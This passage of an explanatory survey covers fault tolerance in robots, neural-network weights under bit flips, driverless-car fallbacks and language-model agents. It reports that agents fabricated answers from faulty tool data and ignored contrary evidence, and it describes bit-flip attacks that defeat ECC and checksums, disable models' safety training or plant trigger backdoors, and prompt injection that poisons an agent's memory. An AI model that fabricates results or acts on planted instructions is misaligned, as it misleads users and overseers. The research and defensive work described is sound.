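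A separate network only partly solves the problem, because ReAP uses the same camera images as the policy and a dirty lens would mislead both. Recova's task policy uses an overhead camera and one on each wrist. Its monitor also has a front camera, so it can detect a fallen tile that the arms are hiding from the policy.

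## Neural networks with corrupted weights or arithmetic (2018 onwards)

The failure monitors on robot arms are designed for a policy that has not changed since training. A network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, stored as bits, and a physical disturbance can flip a bit and so change a weight. If the computer keeps using the wrong number and reports no error, engineers call it silent data corruption.

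Cosmic radiation can flip a bit by disturbing the charge in a memory cell or circuit. A defective or worn chip may store a bit wrongly, or get the same calculation wrong every time. Attackers can also flip bits using a weakness called Rowhammer. Main memory holds each bit as electric charge in rows of cells, and accessing one row very frequently drains charge from the rows beside it. Someone who can run an ordinary program on the machine may therefore be able to change data that the program has no permission to access.

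An arithmetic error may corrupt only one result, but an error in a stored weight corrupts every calculation that uses the weight until it is repaired or reloaded.

### What one flipped bit can do

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit number with one sign bit s, five exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and ten fraction bits that encode a whole number m. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

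(−1)^s × (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15).

For 0.5, s and m are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The other flips are much milder:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| The three middle exponent bits | 0.125, 0.031 or 0.002 |
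| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Fifteen of the 16 possible flips leave the weight between −0.5 and 1, and a change of that size in one weight hardly affects a large network. The sixteenth produces an output so large that the layer's other outputs hardly matter.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of single bit flips on 19 image classifiers with 32-bit weights. In nearly all of them, between 40% and 51% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip would cut accuracy by more than a tenth. The harmful flips were all from 0 to 1 and almost all in the exponent. About half the weights were not vulnerable because a flip that makes a negative weight huge tends to produce a huge negative output, which these networks replace with zero. In a version that let negative outputs through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable.

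A random flip is still unlikely to hit a vulnerable bit. In the classifier VGG16, about 42% of weights were vulnerable to a flip in their top exponent bit. That is one bit in 32, so roughly one random flip in 76 would do serious damage.

### Dangerous faults in driving software

A driving system has further protection because its networks are only part of the software. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two complete self-driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulated traffic. They corrupted the processor's working state and the outputs of software modules, but not the stored weights.

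They first injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, and none created a hazard. About 2% of the single-bit faults silently changed a driving command, but the car recovered every time. About 7% of the injections crashed or froze the software, which a backup computer should be able to handle. The systems recalculated their commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. Filters smoothed out sudden jumps, and in most scenes the car had room for a small mistake.

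To find the exceptions, the researchers built a tool called DriveFI. It predicts how a fault would change the safety margin

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. DriveFI looks for faults that would turn a positive margin into a zero or negative one. Simulating all 98,400 candidate faults would have taken 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of these did create a hazard when the researchers ran them.

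All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, the car was accelerating at about 120 km/h when another driver cut in, reducing the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. Because fewer than 1% of scenes were vulnerable, random tests can easily miss the danger, as the first 5,000 did.

DriveFI's faults set module outputs to their minimum or maximum values, so the results are weak evidence of how often real hardware errors would cause a crash. The results may also understate the danger of damaged weights. The car recalculates 100 times a second, which removes a brief error, but it would use the same damaged weight each time.

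### Deliberate bit flips

Many networks now store their weights as 8-bit integers. These have no exponent, so one flip can shift a weight by at most about half its range, which makes random flips much less dangerous. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found that 100 random flips in an 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when they chose the most harmful bits, flipping 13 of the 93 million cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories.

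Those flips were simulated, but Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced real ones in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. They produced only eight flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, but a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. As in the 0.5 example, it changed the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. They found no flips when they tested an RTX 3080 and an A100.

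NVIDIA advised owners to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these GPUs, ECC can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. With three flipped bits, it may "correct" the wrong bit without reporting an error. ECC could have corrected all eight flips in *GPUHammer*, so the advice was reasonable. But ECC takes up 6.25% of the A6000's memory and can slow networks by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

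In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated ECC. They first turned ECC off on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. ECC could have corrected more than 99% of these, but 387 blocks contained two flips and two blocks contained three.

The A6000 was the only card on which they could repeat the attack with ECC enabled, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't offer the setting. They caused an uncorrectable error on it about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until it was reset. They estimate that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes. They also produced triple flips that ECC silently miscorrected. Even when ECC detected a double flip, the GPU kept using the bad data for about 10 milliseconds before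 it shut down the program. These gaps let an ordinary user's program gain privileged access with ECC enabled.

ECC is still worth using because it corrects nearly all bit flips, including accidental ones. *GPUThor* shows that ECC alone is not enough to protect an A6000 that runs untrusted programs, and it is probably not enough for the three similar cards either. The paper did not test data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use a different type of memory.

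### Range limits and checksums

The simplest software defence is to limit values to their normal range. If a weight of 32,768 multiplies an input of 1, a limit of 6 reduces the layer's output from 32,768 to 6. Hong and colleagues found that this limit cut the share of vulnerable weights in the classifier AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Developers often have to retrain the network with the limit. A limit also does not report errors, so damage can build up unnoticed, and it does little against errors that stay within the normal range. The 13 bit flips that ruined ResNet-18 left every weight within the range that 8 bits allow.

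A checksum can detect such changes. It is a short summary of a group of weights, such as their total, which the computer calculates while the network is intact and later recalculates to see whether it has changed. RADAR, an early defence for image classifiers, stored a checksum for each group and switched off any group whose checksum changed.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested RADAR on language models and found that an attacker who knew the method could get past it with one extra flip. If RADAR checked each group of weights by a simple total, for example, one flip could add 64 to one weight and another could subtract 64 from a second weight in the same group, leaving the total unchanged. RADAR also failed when damage was widespread. Liu and Chen flipped 0.03% of the weight bits at random, an average of about 1.2 flips for each group of 512 eight-bit weights (4,096 bits ×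 0.0003). RADAR therefore switched off much of the network, and the model failed in every trial.

A longer checksum, such as a cryptographic hash, is much harder to evade, but the computer still has to read every weight to calculate it. In Liu and Chen's GPU version of RADAR, even the short checksums more than doubled the time to generate each word fragment on the two largest models they timed.

### LM-Fix

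A computer can also test a network by running it on an input whose correct output is already known. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. Before the model enters service, LM-Fix runs a fixed text through it and stores the last layer's output. Each time the model has prepared a response to a user, LM-Fix runs the fixed text again. An intact model gives exactly the same output, so any difference indicates a fault. The user receives the response only if the test passes.

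The test text has to be fairly long. The researchers injected 500,000 single flips into each of ten models with 1 billion to about 30 billion weights. The table gives the range across the models, with text length in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Length of test text | Single flips detected | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66–97% | 0.5–0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
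| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend 200 tokens. Their abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, but five of the ten models fell short of that at this length. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest-value bits and made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text. Several flips together are easier to detect than one. If the test has a 91% chance of detecting each flip and the chances are independent, it misses both of two flips less than 1% of the time.

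When the test fails, LM-Fix tries to repair the model in four steps:

1. It clears the processor's cache, a small, fast temporary memory, and repeats the test. If the test now passes, the fault was in the cache and the repair is finished.
2. It compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the damaged layer.
3. It uses further stored outputs to find which columns and which rows of the layer's weight table are wrong. The damaged weights lie where these rows and columns cross.
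4. It calculates the original weights from the stored outputs.

In the last step, LM-Fix recovers the original weights by ordinary algebra. Suppose that three weights are 3, 5 and 2, and the test input multiplies them by 1, 2 and 4. The stored output is 3 + 10 + 8 = 21. A bit flip then changes the 5 to 69. Once LM-Fix has located the damaged weight, it solves 3 + 2w + 8 = 21 and gets w = 5. Each additional damaged weight requires another stored output, and LM-Fix stores enough to restore up to 50 weights in each layer. It treats each weight's bit pattern as a whole number, which avoids rounding errors and makes the repair exact.

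The repair data take up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Repair was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, which matters most for a device that would have to download the model over a slow connection.

LM-Fix also detected and repaired every case of two published attacks that disable a language model's safety training with 5 to 25 flips. These tests covered only one model, and neither attack was designed to evade LM-Fix. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) objects that a single fixed test may leave some parts of the model unused. An attacker who knew the test could look for harmful flips in those parts. Changing the test text periodically would make this harder, but LM-Fix would need new reference data from an intact model each time.

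### Locating damage with and without a clean copy

BitFlipScope needs no repair data prepared in advance. A language model passes its data through a series of similar blocks, and BitFlipScope looks for the faulty one.

If a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope runs the same text through the clean and damaged copies and compares the results after each block. The first clear difference marks the damaged block. BitFlipScope then narrows the search to one part of the block, uses checksums to find the table of weights that has changed, and compares the individual weights in that table. For a model with 16 blocks, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion. Replacing the damaged weights with clean ones restored full accuracy in every case tested.

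Without a clean copy, it uses the fact that each block adds a correction to the data it receives:

output = input + α × correction.

Normally α is 1. BitFlipScope varies α between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and measures the model's errors on a set of questions with known answers. Small changes to α make little difference in a healthy block, but in a damaged block the errors increase sharply when α goes up and decrease when it goes down. BitFlipScope then sets α to zero for the damaged block, and the model runs without it.

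Karamat and colleagues tested this on two versions of the language model Llama, using multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Intact | After one flip | With the damaged block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| 8 billion weights | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

This is "just good enough" recovery, like that of the underwater vehicle that turned off a weak thruster and its partner. It regains at least 80% of the lost accuracy, but a model 10 to 13 points worse than before may not be good enough for its task.

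The tests were also favourable to BitFlipScope because the researchers chose flips that did a great deal of damage, at four places in each model. A flip that barely changes the errors on the test questions would leave BitFlipScope little to measure. Liu and Chen cite an attack that uses a single flip to plant behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger, so questions without the trigger would not expose it.

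### Spreading values out by rotation

Liu and Chen's own defence reduces the harm from a flip without detecting it. They started by asking why a single flip can ruin a language model even when its weights are 8-bit integers. If a weight is wrong by ΔW and the value it multiplies is x, the output is wrong by

Δy = x × ΔW.

A few of the values inside a language model are far larger than the rest. In the small model OPT-125M, one value reached about 6 while its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same bit flip did about 30 times as much damage when it hit a weight that multiplied the large value. In all three models examined, a catastrophic flip involved one of the most extreme 0.3% of values in its layer.

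Their method, Rotated Robustness, spreads each large value over many positions and changes the weights to compensate. If X is a layer's input, W its weights and Q a rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW),

because a rotation followed by its reverse, Qᵀ, changes nothing. The computer calculates QᵀW once, before deployment, and rotates the inputs during use. In two dimensions, a rotation can turn the pair (6, 0) into (4.24, 4.24). Spread over 512 positions, a value of 6 becomes 6/√512 ≈ 0.27 in each, close to the size of ordinary values. The model's answers stay almost the same, apart from small rounding differences when the computer converts the new weights back to 8-bit integers.

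Liu and Chen counted a model as failed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. With 0.03% of the weight bits flipped at random, an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B model failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials. The four rotated models had no failures in 1,000 trials each. The 3/r rule for failure-free tests therefore gives 95% confidence that each rotated model's failure rate under these conditions is below about 0.3%.

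All eight unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 carefully chosen bit flips. With rotation, two small models failed after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six survived all 100. To recreate the effect of one ruinous flip in a rotated model, an attacker had to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits. Liu and Chen caution that a different attack might need fewer.

The method added 5% to 14% to the time taken to read a prompt and 0.5% to 10% to the time taken to generate each token. Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing method that rotates weights to make models easier to compress, did about as well as Liu and Chen's version on the five largest models, though theirs was clearly better on the three smallest.

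Rotation protects only the main weight tables, not the numbers that represent individual words, the normalisation settings, or the scale factors that convert 8-bit integers back to ordinary values. One wrong scale factor changes a whole group of weights. Rotation also doesn't detect or repair errors, so it works best alongside a check that does.

### What integrity checks can't detect

A checksum can show that the stored weights have not changed since it was calculated. A test with a known answer covers more, because it also uses the processor's arithmetic and cache. But LM-Fix runs its test after the model has prepared a response. If a particle strike corrupts one calculation while the model is preparing the response and leaves no lasting damage, the test will pass and the user will receive the wrong answer. Catching that error would require repeating the calculation or checking it as it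 happened.

Intact weights also don't guarantee that the computer uses them correctly. In one of the *GPUBreach* experiments, the attackers left a classifier's weights alone and changed a single instruction in the NVIDIA library that did its arithmetic. This cut accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. A checksum over the weights would still have matched. A known-answer test would probably have caught this crude change, but an attacker who controls the code could make the code behave normally on the test input. A weight checksum doesn't cover activations either. These are the temporary values inside a running model, and someone can alter them without changing the weights.

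The most important limit of a checksum is that it cannot detect faults already in the weights when it was recorded. Suppose an attacker adds images to a training set so that a car's network learns to read any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The developers test the network on ordinary signs, find nothing wrong, and record its checksum. The checksum will match throughout the car's service, because nobody has changed the poisoned weights. LM-Fix has the same limitation, since it records its reference data just before the model enters service.

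A checksum published by the original developer helps against someone who swaps the file during a download, but not against someone who tampered with the training data. Developers have to look for poisoning before they record the reference, by checking where the data came from and testing the model for hidden behaviour. Repair can even help the attacker. If a chance bit flip disabled the response to the yellow sticker, LM-Fix would detect the change and restore the poisoned weight exactly, just as restarting from a clean image brings back the bug that let an attacker in.

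## What driverless cars do when they cannot continue (2023 onwards)

A car that detects a damaged network or a blinded sensor may have no time for repairs while carrying passengers in traffic, so it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International's J3016 standard defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, has to reach that condition by itself, while a Level 3 vehicle can rely on a person who is ready to take over.

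The definition sets no minimum standard of safety for the place where the car stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for adding one. He says a car is arguably only Level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a traffic lane when a human driver would not pause there.

A car in trouble has four main options:

| Response | When it makes sense | What it depends on | Main danger |
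|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, perhaps more slowly | The car has lost something it can do without, such as one of several overlapping cameras | A correct estimate of what still works | The fault is worse than the car estimates |
| Ask a remote worker | The car works but cannot interpret the scene | A radio link and a free worker | The car blocks traffic while it waits |
| Pull over | The car can drive a short way but should not finish the trip | A clear path and somewhere to stop | The extra movement causes harm |
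| Stop in the lane | The car cannot see or steer reliably, or has just hit someone | The brakes | Another vehicle hits it from behind |

The best choice also depends on the road. Suppose that a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 metres per second on a city street, the driver needs 15 + 8 = 23 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second on a freeway, the driver needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres, so stopping in the lane just beyond a bend is far more dangerous on a freeway. Each fault that rules out one of the four responses shrinks the car's recoverable region.

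### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Exponent found that the software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible because it clears the lane. A side camera captured the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because it registered abnormal wheel slip, not because it had recognised someone underneath. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would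 not have driven on without checking.

The monitor and the fallback both operated, and the harm came from the diagnosis that connected them. The F-16's automatic pull-up needed no diagnosis, but a car that has been in a collision does, because either staying still or pulling over can be the wrong choice. A car that is unsure what it has hit can still stay where it is until someone looks, since blocking a city lane usually does much less harm than moving when it shouldn't.

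Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a collision like this one. It estimated that the old software would have caused a similar risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even to show by road testing alone that the problem arose less than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without an occurrence, by the 3/r rule, and its driverless cars had covered about 5 million.

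California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

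### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm their decision first. The blackout produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

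A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose that ten workers each handle one request a minute. Hardly anyone waits if five requests arrive per minute, but if 15 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker. Delays can also cause further delays. Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

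The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes the consequences in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports a Bay Area fleet of just over 800.

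Stopping to ask staff for help is a cautious fallback for one car on an ordinary day. During the blackout, this fallback suffered a common-cause failure because all the cars relied on the same staff and needed to ask the same question at the same time. The surge in requests also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, which the city relied on to get stopped cars moved.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Smith said the cars might have lost all contact with the remote workers or rejected every suggestion from them. Waymo's explanation points to overload instead, though it does not rule out lost connections in some places.

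Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a better fallback than having each car wait for an answer. An alarm on the length of the queue might have triggered it sooner. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small. It has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, trained more hotline staff and begun to rank requests by urgency. At the hearing it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were per remote worker, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether these changes would be enough in an earthquake.

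Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require a backup for them, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* quotes Senator Ed Markey's warning that hostile groups might physically take over remote centres overseas and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. That would require more control than remote workers have if they can only make suggestions that the car may reject.

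### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, lists six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June.

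Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. Waymo released another update on November 6, and three days later three cars drove into a coned-off section of Highway 101 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). The next day a Waymo tried to pass a police "traffic break", in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

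California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month. In the recall, it reported no collisions or injuries from vehicles entering closed lanes.

There is no public evidence that a runtime check recognised any of these closures in time and triggered a fallback. In its report on the first 13 entries, Waymo mentions no alarm, request for help or attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. News accounts of the November filing mention none either.

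Waymo attributes the first recall to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If a car didn't recognise the zone, the zone would not have triggered a fallback. In the second case, one part of the software may have detected the closure and been overridden by another, but Waymo doesn't say how often that happened.

SFist (2026) reports that a man whose Waymo drove through cones in May posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over before the car entered the zone. If so, the car or its operators had noticed that something was wrong, and human help did not keep the car out. Waymo's recall report does not mention a takeover, and a single passenger's video is weak evidence of what the operator did.

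A flooding incident in April is a clearer case of detection without an adequate response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, Waymo says that an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop.

The June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a zone. Most of these measures still depend on the car recognising where it is, and the later entries into construction zones are consistent with recognition continuing to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby made the same objection to monitors that share a learned component's perception. A record of planned closures, supplied from outside the car, is a partly independent check, but it can't include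 a lane that a road crew or the police have just closed.

The entries were rare for any one car. Waymo said in May that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 11 entries over 40 days in the autumn amount to about one in 36,000 trips through a zone, although the daily figure presumably includes many zones on city streets, so the rate on freeways would be higher. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but crash statistics are a poor measure of this problem because a car can speed past road workers without hitting anyone.

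In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argued in June that Waymo had three times applied a quick fix and kept operating, and that the problem had returned each time. The other two cases involved flooded roads and stopped school buses. Koopman doubts that a company can track every hazard in real time, and asks why anyone should believe that the next quick fix will work. Events in the autumn strengthened that criticism. In November, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's school-bus update had failed, because most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

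Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, after a car following a police officer's directions was in a collision when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the update for this recall by November 6. The update addresses a different weakness from the one in the freeway cases, because this car had interpreted the situation correctly before it lost sight of the officer.

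### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standard for how a driverless car must fall back. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports and recalls, which come after something has gone wrong.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre. Except in a serious failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds first, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping at that rate from the top permitted speed of 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft for automated driving, with a vote scheduled for June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a structured safety case, monitor their vehicles in service and report problems.

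The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require a minimal risk condition and in-service reporting. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets broader requirements for high-risk AI systems, which must withstand errors and faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data. These requirements don't apply directly to cars, which remain under vehicle law, but the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

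California has the most direct powers over the cars in these three cases. It requires a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition and to have a communication link with its operator. A state law, AB 1777, whose main duties began in July 2026, also requires a staffed emergency line and lets emergency officials mark off an area. The company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The law addresses part of what went wrong in the blackout, if the company's staff and the radio links can handle the demand.

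The DMV can also restrict a permit before anyone is hurt, as it did in November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so for now a person is again the fallback.

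## Language-model agents that retry, roll back and undo (2024 onwards)

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model writes a request, such as "send $500 to Bob", and ordinary software called the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The harness also stores the conversation and any long-term notes. Unlike a robotaxi on a freeway, an agent can usually stop at any moment without endangering anyone. But stopping can leave a job half done, and it doesn't undo an email or payment already sent.

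A tool may fail, or report success without having done anything. Someone may also plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that an agent built on a leading model followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases on InjecAgent, a set of tests from 2024. The paper also cites a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the hidden instructions to its long-term memory, and recalled them later on other websites. Memory can also fail without an attacker. Harnesses summarise long conversations to shorten them, and in one set of tests the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set.

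### When a tool fails or lies

Most tests of agents assume that the tools work. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a program that could alter, delay or drop tools' replies before they reached the agent. To get a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussion threads from public tool projects, about 14,800 of which described failures. They then ran 25 tasks with two sizes of the model gpt-oss (20 billion and 120 billion weights) and three agent frameworks. Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the program, three times with the program passing replies through unchanged, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

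The average task-completion score, as judged by a second language model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished fewer of its faulted runs (91.1% against 95.6%), but the confidence interval for that gap just includes zero.

Part of the drop was probably unavoidable. About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so retrying could not restore the tool, and no agent can report data it cannot get. Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress test because public bug reports over-represent persistent faults. The finding about size comes from a single family of models and may not hold for the much stronger models now in use.

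Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, designed a fairer test of recovery, because each of their 30 tasks had another route to the right answer. Four agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs. The agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, and in the rest they admitted failure or gave no result. The type of fault made a large difference:

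| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| System refuses access to a file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database is locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it had, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for this. But the total would still mislead anyone who read the report, and an error message would have served them better.

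Kaynar and colleagues found that agents rarely questioned incomplete or corrupted data. In 554 of the 609 runs with such faults, the agent repeated the tool call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped much, because the tool kept returning the same bad data and the agent needed a different source.

They also tested a monitor. Its first version asked a language model whether the final answer looked fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The later version uses ordinary code to check whether the figures in the answer appear in the tools' output, and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. A stronger model also watches the run once an error appears. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Its recalculation would still accept the $32,000 total, which is the correct sum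 of the rows the tool returned, because the agent and the check rely on the same incomplete data, just as the car monitor and the driving software share a perception component.

A tool that falsely reports success is similarly hard to catch. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included an airline tool that returned "success" without changing the reservation, which the agent could discover only by reading the reservation again. Across all the benchmark's faults, agents relied on the false information in 44 runs where evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of those runs. A harness could improve on this by automatically reading back every important change.

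Even when agents can see evidence of an error, they often don't act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

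After a harness detects a fault, it has to choose a remedy. A timeout calls for another attempt, but a malformed request needs correcting and an outdated document needs replacing. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a controller that classifies each fault, picks a matching remedy and stops when it exhausts a fixed budget. It completed 98.8% of 100 test tasks, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying. When only one recovery attempt was allowed, the gap widened to 94.0% against 85.3%. These tests favour the controller because the faults belonged to categories it had rules for.

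### Paying twice

Many agent frameworks save the agent's state as it works, so that after an error they can restore a checkpoint and try again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, explain how this can go wrong with a payment:

1. A user asks the agent to send $500 to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the payment. The bank carries it out.
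3. The agent asks Bob's receipt service for confirmation. The service sends back a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of having paid.
5. It sends the payment again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob has $1,000.

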